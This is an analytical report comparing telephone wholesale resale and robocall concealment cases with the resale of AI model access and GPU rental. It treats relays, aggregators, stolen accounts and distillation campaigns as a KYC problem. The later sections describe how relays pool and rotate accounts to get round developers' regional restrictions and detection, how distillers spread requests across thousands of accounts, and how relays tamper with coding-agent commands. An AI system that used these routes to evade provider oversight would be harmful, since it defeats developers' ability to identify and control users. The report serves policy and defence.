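# Telecom wholesale resale as a precedent for identifying the users of resold cloud compute and AI model access

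## How telephone capacity, GPUs and model access are resold

Resale means buying a service from one company and selling it on, and much of the telephone system works this way. A firm can sell phone service without owning a cable, a radio mast or a block of telephone numbers, because it can buy network capacity, call carriage and numbers from wholesale carriers, the telecom companies that supply resellers. The firm may then sell to an end user, the person or organisation that makes the calls, or to another reseller. In both cases the wholesale carrier has a contract only with its direct customer, and it often does not know who is calling.

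AI services now pass through similar chains. Companies that train AI models, called model developers, sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model, and other companies resell that access. Compute providers rent GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to firms that rent them out again. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a supplier to establish who its customer is, but in a resale chain that customer may be another intermediary. Telephone regulators have worked on this problem for years, mostly because of fraudulent and unwanted calls. They have tried registers, call tracing, signed calls, vetting duties and limits on resale. Judging whether their experience applies to AI takes some knowledge of what each industry resells.

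### What telephone companies resell

Telephone companies resell transmission capacity, telephone numbers and signalling addresses. These are separate products, and a firm can buy each from a different supplier.

Companies trade transmission capacity as leased circuits, which are fixed links that one company rents from another, or as call minutes. They trade minutes because every phone company has to deliver calls to networks it isn't connected to. A company can either connect directly with the destination carrier or hand the call to a wholesale carrier that can reach it (Brodsky, 2025, *How Do Wholesale Carriers Fit In the Global Traffic Picture?*). Mobile operators and cable companies rely heavily on wholesalers for international calls. Wholesale carriers delivered about 257 billion minutes in 2022, or 72% of international traffic, according to TeleGeography's *Ranking the World's Largest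 International Voice Carriers* (2024). For calls to Sub-Saharan Africa and South America the share was over 87%, which suggests that coverage is a large part of what wholesalers sell, since a Canadian cable company, for example, has little reason to negotiate with every operator in Chad.

A wholesale carrier pools the traffic of many buyers, and carriers commonly send each call by the cheapest route available at that moment, so two calls from the same caller can pass through different companies. Traceback means finding where a call began by asking each carrier in turn who handed it the call. The North American Numbering Council, which advised the US regulator on telephone numbers, noted that, as a result of this routing, several traces may follow different paths back to one originator.

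Resale also lets small firms serve niche markets. A mobile virtual network operator (MVNO) sells mobile service over another operator's radio network. *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security* (2025), a decision by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, mentions services for frequent travellers, vehicles and remote monitoring equipment. Voice over Internet Protocol (VoIP) carries calls over a broadband connection, and a VoIP provider can operate with little more than software and wholesale contracts. In the United States, where the law protects many kinds of resale, a voice provider must appear in a register, the Robocall Mitigation Database, before other companies may accept its calls. The register held over 11,000 filings in July 2026, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) by the US telecom regulator, the Federal Communications Commission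 (FCC).

Telephone numbers are also resold. In the US, an administrator under contract to the FCC assigns numbers in blocks, and the company that receives a block becomes its provider of record. Until 2015, VoIP providers had to get numbers through a conventional carrier, except in limited trials. Most still buy them from another company. In *Combatting Illegal Robocalls Through FCC Numbering Policies*, the FCC (2026) counted 133 VoIP providers with permission to get numbers directly from the administrator, against more than 1,860 that report subscribers. The Cloud Communications Alliance, a trade group that opposes tighter limits on number resale, names Bandwidth, Telnyx, Sinch and Lumen among the carriers whose numbers are resold in *FCC Proposes Significant Changes to Numbering Policies Targeting Robocalls and Number Resale*.

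Businesses want these numbers largely because people are more likely to answer local calls. The North American Numbering Council cites a US Department of Agriculture study in which 49% of participants said caller ID influenced whether they picked up, and they were much more willing to answer an in-state number. An online shop with no premises can show a local number in every city it serves. A misleading number can also protect people. The Council gives the example of a domestic violence shelter in Georgia whose calls appear to come from New York.

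Incoming calls to a phone number generally have to pass through the network of the company that first received the number, but outgoing calls can leave through any carrier connected to the caller's provider. The provider of record may therefore carry none of the calls that display its numbers. The North American Numbering Council adds that wholesalers in many cases have information only about the customers they connect directly.

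Some mobile operators have leased signalling addresses, which subscribers never see, to other firms. Before a mobile network can deliver a text message or a call to a phone abroad, it exchanges control messages with other networks, for example to learn where the phone is. On older 2G and 3G networks, those messages travel to and from a Global Title, an address that an operator makes from one of its own mobile numbers. According to Ofcom, lessees use Global Titles to run MVNOs that have their own switching equipment, send appointment reminders and login codes in bulk, check whether numbers are valid, and test networks for security flaws. Some lessees sub-lease them to others.

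Messages sent from a leased Global Title appear to come from its owner and benefit from the owner's reputation. For example, a message that appears to come from an established British operator may come from a company unknown to the receiving operator. If the lessee also routes its messages around the owner's network, the owner cannot monitor them directly. Ofcom found that bad actors had used leased Global Titles to track people's phones and intercept messages, and it banned new leases in April 2025.

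### Resale of AI services

Legitimate resale of AI services has grown for much the same reasons. Model developers sell access directly and through large cloud companies, whose marketplaces let a business add a model to its existing cloud account. OpenRouter, for instance, lists Google, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock (Amazon's model service) as alternative routes to a single Anthropic model. Cloud companies also have resellers, which typically buy cloud services at a discount and sell them to local businesses with support and a bill in the local currency. Access can therefore pass from a developer to a cloud company to a reseller before it reaches the end user.

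OpenRouter is an API aggregator, a company that offers many models from many suppliers through one interface. It advertises more than 10 million users and over 80 providers, the firms that run the models. A customer signs up with a Google or GitHub account or with MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, and then buys credits. The customer can pay by card, Alipay or cryptocurrency, according to OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions*. When the customer's software requests a particular model, OpenRouter chooses a provider that hosts it and forwards the request. If that provider returns an error, OpenRouter sends the request to the next one. OpenRouter deducts the provider's list price from the customer's credits and makes money from a fee on credit purchases. It logs the time, the model and the amount of text processed, but by default it doesn't keep a copy of the prompt or the answer.

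Providers can report abusive accounts to OpenRouter, which gives them some recourse against users they did not sign up themselves. Customers can also use API keys from their own accounts with a provider, which gives the provider a direct relationship with them. Aggregation therefore does not always hide the customer, but it allows a provider to run a model for someone it has never dealt with.

The customer may not know who the provider is either. In autumn 2026 the security company Dragos reported that it had sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each prompt containing a unique web address and a set of fake login keys. If someone tried to use a key, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read. At least three providers showed signs of a leak, according to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter removed three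 providers and withdrew its no-retention label from 125 model listings, but by 1 December it had not named the three providers. Rašić (2026) concluded in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* that users have to vet specific providers and send requests only to those.

GPU capacity passes through a chain of rental contracts. A data-centre operator may own the building and the servers and rent a whole cluster to a cloud company, which rents it out by the hour under its own brand. Brokers match customers who need chips for a few weeks with operators that have idle ones. The contract determines what the operator can observe. An operator that manages the software may see which accounts run which jobs, while one that rents out bare machines mainly sees electricity use and network traffic.

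### Call, Prompt and GPU

Three invented cases make these arrangements concrete. All of them describe chains in which nobody has yet gone looking for the end user.

In an example call, a fraudster opens an account with a small VoIP reseller under a false company name. The reseller has no network, so it buys outgoing calls from Carrier 1, a wholesale carrier. It bought the number that the victim will see from another company, the provider of record. Carrier 1 puts the call on the public network, where it passes through Carrier 2 and then Carrier 3 to Carrier 4, the victim's phone company. Each handover between two companies is called a hop.

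| Party in Call | Knows | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | The reseller; the victim's number | Which carriers will handle the call |
| VoIP reseller | The name, payment and internet address the fraudster used; Carrier 1; the provider of record | Whether the name is real; the route after Carrier 1 |
| Provider of record | That the reseller has the number | The fraudster; that the call took place |
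| Carrier 1 | The reseller; both telephone numbers; Carrier 2 | The fraudster |
| Carriers 2 and 3 | The company before and the company after; both telephone numbers | The reseller; the fraudster |
| Carrier 4 | Carrier 3; the victim; the number on display | The fraudster; the reseller |

The FCC's *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026), a draft of proposed rules, uses two terms for the start of this chain. The reseller "initiates" the call on the fraudster's behalf, and Carrier 1, whose equipment places it on the network, "originates" it. The chain of contracts could easily be longer. If the reseller had bought its service from another reseller, which bought from Carrier 1, the middle company would have a contract and send invoices, but on the FCC's understanding it would not be in the technical path of the call.

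In Prompt, a user pays a relay, an unauthorised service that forwards its customers' requests to a model through other people's accounts. The relay controls a pool of these accounts and sends the user's request through one that a stranger registered and sold, along with requests from dozens of other customers.

| Party in Prompt | Knows | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| User | The relay's web address and prices | Whose account carries the request; whether the promised model really answered |
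| Relay | The user's login and payment; the full request and answer; the account it used | The user's real name, unless it asked |
| Account holder | Who bought the account | The user; what the requests contain |
| Model developer | The account holder's registration details; the full request; the internet address it came from | The user; possibly that a relay exists |

The developer here can read every word of the request, whereas the carriers in Call normally don't have the content. But the developer may still have the wrong person's name on the account, and only the relay can connect the request with the user who sent it.

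In GPU resale, for example, a company wants several hundred chips for two months to train a model. It signs a contract with a broker, which rents the chips from an overseas data-centre operator. The operator bought its servers from a hardware seller, and its direct customer is the broker. The company's engineers log in remotely and the chips never move, which matters because the United States restricts the export of advanced chips.

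| Party in GPU | Knows | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Renting company | The broker; its own purpose; perhaps the data centre's location | Who else has access to the site; what the broker told the operator |
| Broker | The company's name and payment; the operator; the size and length of the rental | What the company runs on the chips |
| Data-centre operator | The broker; which machines are busy; the network addresses that connect to them | The company, unless the broker names it; the purpose of the work |
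| Hardware seller | The operator; the delivery address | The broker; the company |

The GPU rental is slower and more expensive than a phone call. Carriers must route a call at once, and it may last a minute. The GPU operator had time to ask the broker who the chips were for before the rental began, and then has two months of steady use to observe.

### Two meanings of "upstream"

"Upstream" has opposite meanings in the telephone and cloud industries. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) proposes to define it as nearer to the source of a call. A call starts with the caller, so under this definition a reseller is upstream of Carrier 1 even though it is Carrier 1's customer. The FCC proposed the definition partly because a telephone industry coalition had mistakenly described wholesale carriers as upstream of the resellers whose calls they sign.

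Software engineers use "upstream" to mean closer to the company that produces a service and further from the people who use it. Rašić's "upstream provider" is the company that hosts the model and sells its output through OpenRouter. The telephone industry uses the word the same way for numbers, which pass from the administrator down to the subscriber. The North American Numbering Council refers to resellers that purchase wholesale services "from upstream providers", meaning their suppliers.

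The difference affects how a telephone rule translates to AI services. A know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) duty requires a telephone company to vet the companies that hand it calls, so Carrier 1 must vet the reseller, its buyer. The equivalent duty for an AI service would make a model developer vet whoever buys access and sends it requests, a party most AI engineers would call downstream. "Supplier" and "buyer" are safer words for AI services because they refer to the contract, not the direction of flow.

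## How resale hid the origin of telephone calls

The fraudster in the example call gave the reseller a false name. A real name would have made little difference to Carriers 2, 3 and 4, because the reseller had no reason to send it with the call. Resale conceals a caller when someone with a reason to know who is calling, such as the victim, the victim's phone company or an investigator, cannot tell from the information that arrives with the call. A company earlier in the chain may still have the caller's name on file.

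### Incidental, tolerated and deliberate concealment

Resale can hide a caller's identity simply because nobody needed to pass it on. A wholesale carrier can bill its customer and deliver the call without knowing the caller's name. Sellers of phone numbers are often in the same position. The FCC cites staff of Maine's utilities commission, who reported that some wholesalers claim to lack "clear visibility" into what happens to numbers from their own blocks, because the numbers pass through several layers of resale. Leasing a Global Title can hide the sender of a signalling message in much the same way.

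Sellers tolerate concealment when they have reason to ask who is calling but choose not to. A company that charges by the minute earns as much per minute from scam calls as from legitimate ones, and a customer who dislikes questions can switch to another seller. Concealment is deliberate when someone removes or falsifies information to mislead others about where a call came from.

These labels describe what one company did at one hop, so a single call can involve all of them. For example, the caller may lie to the reseller, the reseller may not check, and the carriers further along may never need the name. The labels matter because the remedies differ. A duty to keep records and pass them on may fix incidental concealment fairly cheaply, but it does little about a company that falsifies its records. An outsider sees the same thing in every case, a number that can't be traced to the caller.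 To tell tolerance from ignorance, an investigator has to find out what the seller knew.

### Phantom traffic and the WorldCom allegations

One well-known form of deliberate concealment harmed telephone companies. US long-distance carriers paid fees, called access charges, to the local companies that completed their calls. The fee depended partly on where the call began, which the local company judged by comparing the caller's number with the number dialled. If a call arrived without the caller's number, or with a false one, the local company could not bill it correctly. The industry called these calls phantom traffic.

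In July 2003, federal prosecutors were reportedly investigating whether WorldCom, a long-distance company that was renaming itself MCI, had avoided hundreds of millions of dollars in fees by passing off long-distance calls as local ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Allegations of Large-Scale Fraud by MCI Investigated*, the inquiry began after Texas customers of another phone company, SBC, noticed that their caller ID showed long-distance calls as local. The Sun Journal reported an allegation that six to nine small companies had helped disguise the calls.

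In a lawsuit filed that September, AT&T accused WorldCom of a more elaborate scheme. It alleged that WorldCom and another carrier, Onvoy, had used intermediaries to send domestic calls through Canada, and that codes showing the calls' origin were removed on the way. AT&T then received the calls, delivered them to small local companies with high fees, and paid those fees. If the allegation was true, WorldCom had made a competitor pay to complete calls from WorldCom's customers.

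WorldCom denied it. The company argued that least-cost routing, which means sending calls by the cheapest route, was legal and that AT&T did it too. WorldCom sent about 8% of its traffic to companies that specialise in such routing, according to Converge Digest's *MCI Launches Review of Least Cost Routing Operations* (2003). By WorldCom's account in Converge Digest's *MCI Responds to AT&T's Claims*, only 0.5% of that portion went through Onvoy, which would be about 0.04% of all its traffic. Those figures help to estimate how much money AT&T could have lost through Onvoy, but they don't show whether WorldCom hid the origin of calls. Pinsent Masons' *AT&T and WorldCom settle racketeering dispute* distinguishes that practice, which may be unlawful, from least-cost routing, which is lawful.

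AT&T and WorldCom settled all their claims against each other in early 2004, and AT&T settled separately with Onvoy, so no court decided who was right. WorldCom said that it had stopped using such routing services, according to InternetNews' *Legal Battle Ended for AT&T, MCI*. In March 2005, MCI's annual report, *Form 10-K*, listed the prosecutors' investigation as still open, along with an FCC review of whether the company had withheld, replaced or altered callers' numbers. That August, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (2005) agreed not to prosecute MCI for the accounting fraud that had bankrupted WorldCom, but the agreement did not cover the call-routing allegations.

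The FCC adopted a rule against phantom traffic in 2011, when it overhauled the payments that carriers make to each other. The rule requires the provider that originates a call to send the caller's number with it, and every company that relays the call to pass that number on unchanged. The same overhaul began to phase out many of the fees that companies used phantom traffic to avoid. This weakened the motive for phantom traffic, so it would be hard to credit the rule alone with any later fall.

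WorldCom's callers were mostly ordinary customers with nothing to hide. The alleged deception was about the type of call they were making, and the companies that lost money from it had billing records, lawyers and a strong incentive to investigate. People who receive scam calls have none of these advantages. The 2011 rule also protects only the number, which helps identify a caller only if someone knows who is using it.

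### Sumco Panama's million numbers

Between January and March 2021, ten companies working together made about 5.19 billion recorded calls to 550 million phones, offering to extend people's car warranties. The companies were in fact finding customers for firms that sold new service contracts, and could not extend anyone's warranty. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) called the scheme the "Sumco Panama Operation" in 2022, and its *Forfeiture Order* (2023) identified Roy Cox and Aaron Jones as key participants. Courts had already banned both men from telemarketing, Cox in 2013 and Jones in 2017.

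The calls displayed 1,051,461 different numbers. The group could buy real numbers through resellers, so it didn't need to invent them. In November and December 2020 an intermediary called G4 Telecom arranged purchases from two sellers, Teli Communications and Blitz Telecom. Virtual Telecom and Mobi Telecom, which would make the calls, specified how many numbers they wanted and in which area codes. Davis Telecom paid, and the numbers went to Geist Telecom. An investigator who started from the number on a victim's phone might therefore have reached Geist, which is not on the FCC's list of the companies that dialled. The arrangement was cheap. Bank records show two payments to G4 for numbers, each of about $13,000.

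The numbers came from 297 area codes, and the group matched them to the people it was calling so that the calls looked local. One surgeon interrupted an operation to answer a warranty call because the number resembled that of the hospital's emergency room. Blocking a number was useless because the group never called the same person twice from the same number.

Spreading the calls over so many numbers probably also helped the group avoid detection. Each number averaged about 4,900 calls over the three months, or roughly 55 a day. In a joint letter to the FCC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, and the National Consumer Law Center quote marketing material that warned callers against placing more than 100 calls a day from one number, well above the group's average, because phone companies would soon flag or block the number (EPIC 2024).

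Cox, Jones and their companies hid deliberately. G4 appears to have at least tolerated the concealment. It dealt with the callers directly, discussed their orders over Skype and told Mobi that it had "unlimited capacity" for their traffic. Yet an overseas customer who wants half a million American local numbers is an obvious person to question. Teli and Blitz are harder to classify. Blitz expected to sign a contract with Geist, so it may not have known who would use the numbers, but the size of the order was a reason to ask. The carriers that only passed the calls along could have fully complied with the 2011 rule, because the numbers they received were real.

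Several companies each held part of the evidence of who was behind the calls, and the FCC assembled it from subpoenaed chat logs, bank statements and call records. In July 2022 it directed US carriers to act against the group's traffic. Car-warranty robocalls fell by about 80% that month, according to the monitoring company YouMail. Robokiller, another monitoring company, estimated that they fell from nearly a billion in June to fewer than seven million three months later. The FCC attributes the fall to its own actions, but a lawsuit that Ohio's attorney general filed that July against many of the same people may have contributed. Either way, carriers could stop most of the calls once someone had identified the source, but by then the group had been operating for at least four years.

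The penalty probably mattered less. The FCC fined the group $299,997,000, or $9,000 for each of 33,333 sampled calls. The companies had neither paid nor replied since the FCC proposed the fine in December 2022.

### The case against Avid Telecom

Some of the group's calls went through Avid Telecom, a VoIP provider whose website offered "fresh numbers on a regular rotation". In May 2023 the attorneys general of 48 states and the District of Columbia sued Avid, its owner Michael Lansky and its vice president Stacey Reeves. They allege that Avid sent or attempted more than 24 billion illegal calls (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Court rejects Avid Telecom's attempts to dismiss illegal-robocalls case*, 2024). The calls included Social Security, Medicare and job scams (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Court Decision Denying Avid Telecom's Attempts to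 Dismiss*, 2024).

If Avid only carried calls for companies whose customers it did not know, the concealment would be incidental or tolerated, depending on what Avid had reason to ask, but some of the allegations go further. In a passage of the complaint quoted by EPIC, the states allege that a company called Modok, which had been putting Sumco's calls on the network, gave Sumco a wholesale account so that Modok would not appear as the company where the calls began. Reeves allegedly helped set up the account for Virtual Telecom and obtain more than 800,000 numbers for Sumco's use.

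Resale normally hides the caller only as a side effect, but if the states are right, these companies created a resale relationship deliberately to hide one of themselves. Nobody had to alter the data on any call, because adding a new account to the chain was enough to make a different company look responsible. A rule about passing on the caller's number would therefore not detect this kind of concealment.

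The allegations remain unproven. In May 2024 Judge Cindy Jorgenson refused to dismiss the case or pause it while the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, reviewed the claims, according to *Ariz. Judge Denies Robocalling Defendants' Motion to Dismiss State AGs' Complaint* (Communications Litigation Today, 2024). The parties were still gathering evidence on 14 July 2026, when the court ruled that Maryland did not have to answer Avid's questions under oath unless Avid could show that the state had important information that the four lead states lacked. Those questions included whether Avid had known that the calls were illegal. The judge reasoned that the facts about Avid's conduct and knowledge were the same for every state, according to the legal blog post *DISCOVERY DENIED!* (The Dame, 2026).

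### How often investigators find resold numbers

Sumco Panama and Avid are prominent cases, so they may be unusual. The broadest evidence comes from the FCC, which reported in March 2026 that most of its Enforcement Bureau's robocall investigations have involved resold numbers. The FCC's chairman repeated this finding when he proposed new limits on resale, but his statement doesn't give the number of investigations (Carr (2026), *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*).

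The significance of a majority depends on the base rate, the share of all comparable numbers that are resold. Suppose 60% of investigations involved resold numbers. If 60% of the numbers that businesses use for large calling campaigns are also resold, a resold number is no more likely to turn up in an investigation than one that came straight from the administrator. If only 20% are resold, a resold number is six times as likely to turn up.

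The base rate of resale could be high, since most VoIP companies buy their numbers from someone else, whether or not their customers are honest. However, that is a share of companies rather than of numbers, and a few large companies may hold most of the numbers. The Enforcement Bureau also chooses which cases to open, and if it favours the biggest campaigns, which need the most numbers, its cases may involve more resale than robocalls in general do.

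Even a suitable base rate would not show whether the resellers hid callers intentionally. The FCC writes that resellers obscure business relationships with robocallers "intentionally or not", and a count of cases that "involved" resold numbers includes both kinds. The finding does show that investigators regularly have to work through resellers to reach a caller, but it cannot show that resale causes illegal calls or that most resellers of numbers knowingly ignore them.

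### A wholesaler that keeps carrying the calls

Suppose a wholesale carrier serves 200 resellers and keeps receiving complaints about one of them. The carrier has never dealt with that reseller's customers, and it still carries their calls.

The concealment of a call's origin is incidental before the first complaint, provided nothing else about the traffic looked wrong. The complaint gives the wholesaler a specific reason to ask who is calling. If the wholesaler doesn't ask, or accepts an answer it would never accept from a credit applicant, it is tolerating the concealment. The concealment becomes deliberate if the wholesaler moves the reseller to an account under another name so that the next complaint leads elsewhere.

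The number of complaints is a poor guide to when that change happens, because ten complaints may mean very little across ten million calls but would be alarming across a thousand. A reseller may also drop the customer responsible for each complaint, and the same people may return under a new company name. Cox and Jones had several names available. To the wholesaler, a careful reseller with a persistent fraudster could look much like a careless one, at least for a while. Cutting off the reseller would also cut off its lawful customers.

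The wholesaler has evidence of its own, because it sees the number displayed on every call. EPIC describes a North Carolina lawsuit in which the attorney general compared the number of calls with the number of caller IDs. A legitimate telemarketer might make 100,000 calls from five numbers, or 20,000 calls per number. One defendant made more than 4.4 million calls at an average of 1.08 per number. Such a low ratio is good evidence that a wholesaler had reason to ask about the traffic, even if nobody had complained. But the same test might well have missed Sumco Panama, whose 4,900 calls per number look far more like the telemarketer's pattern, so an ordinary ratio doesn't clear a wholesaler.

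None of the three labels fits a wholesaler that asks who the caller is, gets a truthful answer, gives the name to any investigator who wants it, and still carries the calls because they bring in money. That wholesaler would be at fault for knowingly helping an illegal operation, even though it hid nobody. The states make a similar accusation against Avid. They say it kept transmitting calls after it had been notified about them, according to the Southwest Ledger's *Court rejects attempts to dismiss robocalls lawsuit*. A rule that only required Avid to identify its customers would not have prohibited that conduct.

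## How resold model access hides its users

VoIP resellers mostly sold phone service, and the caller's anonymity was usually a side effect. A relay sells model access to people whom the developer refuses to serve or who want to pay less than the developer charges, so it hides the customer deliberately, as part of the product. The best-documented relays serve China, where neither Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, nor OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supports users.

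### Who runs relays and what they charge

Six of the roughly 30 tenants in a Beijing office building sell Chinese customers access to Claude and other models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Relays also advertise openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao.

Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a supply chain in which most firms do only one or two jobs. Account merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk. A relay pools these accounts, gives customers its own keys, and replaces accounts as the developer closes them. Its customers are programmers, businesses, app makers, and smaller resellers who repackage the access for individuals. If the developer shuts down one relay, another can use the same merchants and serve the same customers.

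Customers usually pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, which leaves a payment record that an American developer can't inspect. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 relays for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) and found that 40 also accepted cryptocurrency.

Developers bill API customers by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. In May 2026 Qian found that relays usually charged one yuan for tokens with an official price of one dollar. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of roughly 86%. Part of the discount comes from differences in the developer's own prices. A heavy user of a $200 monthly subscription can consume far more tokens than $200 would buy through the API, so a relay can split one subscription among several customers and still make money. Relays also use free sign-up credits, university and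 corporate discounts, and other customers' unused allowances.

Some of the supply is stolen. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes criminals hijacking other people's AI accounts and reselling the access, and *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that victims have received fraudulent cloud bills for hundreds of thousands of dollars. An account bought with a stolen card costs the relay almost nothing. Qian could not establish how much of the market depends on theft. The share matters for policy because a developer can remove a pricing gap by itself but can't stop card fraud.

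### What relays can do to their own customers

A relay can also lower its costs at the customer's expense by supplying a cheaper model than it advertises or selling the customer's data.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study from the German security institute CISPA, looked for model substitution by relays. It identified 17 relays used in 187 academic papers and tested three of them closely. Some of the endpoints behaved as if a different model was answering. In one comparison that Qian cites, a relay's "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical benchmark, while the official version scored almost 84%. Anyone who used that relay for a paper on Gemini may have published results about some other model. Three relays are too few to estimate how common substitution is.

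The relay also handles every prompt and answer in readable form. On 8 June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned developers that some relays kept user data on their servers without adequate encryption, so others could leak or sell it (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The ministry also said that the market included both legitimate and unreliable operators.

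Records of programming work are especially valuable because they contain a company's code, the model's attempts to change it, and signs of which attempts worked. Several Chinese developers have claimed that relays offer low prices to attract customers and earn their real profit from these records. Qian treats the claim as unverified, though she found collections of Claude's answers circulating online with no clear origin. If the claim is true, a firm could train a model on Claude's output without sending Claude a request, and that firm could not be identified from even a perfect record of who sent each prompt.

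Relays can do more immediate damage when the customer is using a coding agent, a program that lets a model run commands on the customer's computer. BestHub's *What We Found in 428 AI Relay Services* describes a study of 428 relays that found nine cases of tampering with commands, 17 key leaks and one theft of cryptocurrency. Nine in 428 is only about 2%, but a single altered command can be enough to take over a machine. The researchers also set up their own relays with weak passwords and watched how strangers used them. In 401 of 440 sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user had allowed the agent to run commands without asking first.

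In another test, the same researchers deliberately leaked a key to their own relay on Chinese forums and Telegram. Within days, at least seven other relays were using it to serve their customers, whose prompts passed through a server they had never heard of. In the Prompt example, only the relay could connect a request with its user. But when one relay buys access from another, or uses a key found on a forum, the operator of the relay closest to the developer may be able to tell only that another relay sent the request.

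### What the developer sees

As in the Prompt example, the developer sees only an ordinary-looking account, which many customers may share. The relay can also spread one customer's requests across many accounts. *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, notes that this mixing makes malicious activity hard to detect.

The developer can read the requests, so it can find and close an account that asks for malicious software, or thousands of accounts that send nearly identical prompts. But it can't tell which user of a shared account sent the offending prompt, or whether that person returned the next day through another account.

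News reports in September 2026 gave two figures for the number of relay servers, more than 10,000 and more than 80,000, both from Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and that their count later passed 80,000. The details they published about software and hosting describe that first batch. A longer search would find more relays even if nobody had opened a new one, so the increase doesn't show that the market grew eightfold in a few weeks.

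The number of servers also isn't the number of businesses, since one operator can run many servers. All but 58 of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two free programs by the same author, which anyone can install. Some Chinese programmers run a private relay to avoid trusting a stranger with their prompts. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) points out that companies use similar software to store repeated queries and save money. Team Cymru's researchers looked more closely at 100 of the servers and found that they mostly carried traffic from China to Western AI services, which suggests that corporate gateways are a small part of the count.

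The count may also be too low. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reports that relays mostly run two other programs, one-api and new-api. These programs can account for at most 58 of Team Cymru's first batch. Either the two sources describe different parts of the market, or the scan was much better at recognising some programs than others.

The relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single host could shut down the trade. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong sent about 14 terabytes to one cluster of 304 relays in the United States in eight days. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic and uploaded 58 times as much as they downloaded. Markovic notes that this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but the researchers could not read the prompts. Ordinary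 programming could produce the same pattern, because a coding agent often sends long files and the earlier conversation with each request and receives only a few lines back. A firm collecting answers to train on would, if anything, want long ones, which would make the gap between uploads and downloads smaller.

### Programmers, rival developers and criminals

Public concern about relays is mostly about distillation, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Qian argues that US officials and Anthropic have misread the market, and that the laboratories they accuse of distillation are a handful of customers in a much larger trade. Professors, students, hobbyists and software engineers use relays because they want Claude but can't buy it directly or can't afford the official price. Engineers at several Chinese technology companies said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing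 code, according to WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*. Relay users break Anthropic's terms, but many would presumably buy an ordinary account if they could get one at a price they could afford.

A rival developer wants a model's answers in bulk. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that on 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Sumco Panama spread its calls over a million telephone numbers with much the same effect. A limit on each account would catch little of this traffic, so the model's developer has to find what the accounts have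 in common.

Criminals use relays to hide where their requests come from. Cimpanu reports that relays hide the use of hacked accounts and supply illegal services such as "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. MITRE also lists phishing messages and commands for computer attacks among the uses of relays. A relay's supplier may also be a criminal who stole the accounts, even if everyone using them is an ordinary programmer.

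Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how relay traffic divides among these groups. Chainalysis found that cryptocurrency payments from wallets with suspected links to China rise above normal in the days after an American company releases a new model. Programmers trying the model and a laboratory trying to copy it would both produce that pattern, and Chainalysis says it can't confirm the cause from its data.

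### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

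The companies allegedly reached the models through cloud providers, relays, aggregators that automatically obscure user data, and the developers' own APIs. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. When a developer blocked one route, their software switched to another. Spreading the requests this way kept any single supplier from seeing the whole campaign.

Only the relays on that list exist mainly to hide people. An aggregator that sends requests through its own account hides its customers from the developer as a by-product, unless it attaches an identifier for each user, as some APIs allow. A distiller can use such an aggregator to hide from the developer without the aggregator's knowledge, much as Sumco Panama's traffic passed through carriers that had no reason to know whose calls they were.

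At least one detail in the advisory is wrong as written. The agencies say DeepSeek drew on a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. The mistake may be only in the dates, and it doesn't refute the main accusation, which agrees with what Anthropic had reported in February about three of the six companies. But it is a reason to be cautious about the more specific claims about which model was used to train which.

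China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day, saying that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique. The agencies also call distillation legitimate in general, so the dispute is about how the companies got access and on what scale. eSecurity Planet printed the ministry's response but none from the six companies. According to PC Gamer, the Chinese embassy had called a similar claim in a White House memo "pure slander" in April.

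The agencies advised American developers to do three things immediately. The first is to look for suspicious behaviour, such as a new account that uses its full allowance at once, or a personal subscription with the traffic of a large company. The second is to alter answers subtly when they suspect distillation, to make the stolen data less useful. The third is to compare observations with cloud companies and aggregators, since each may see only a small part of a large campaign.

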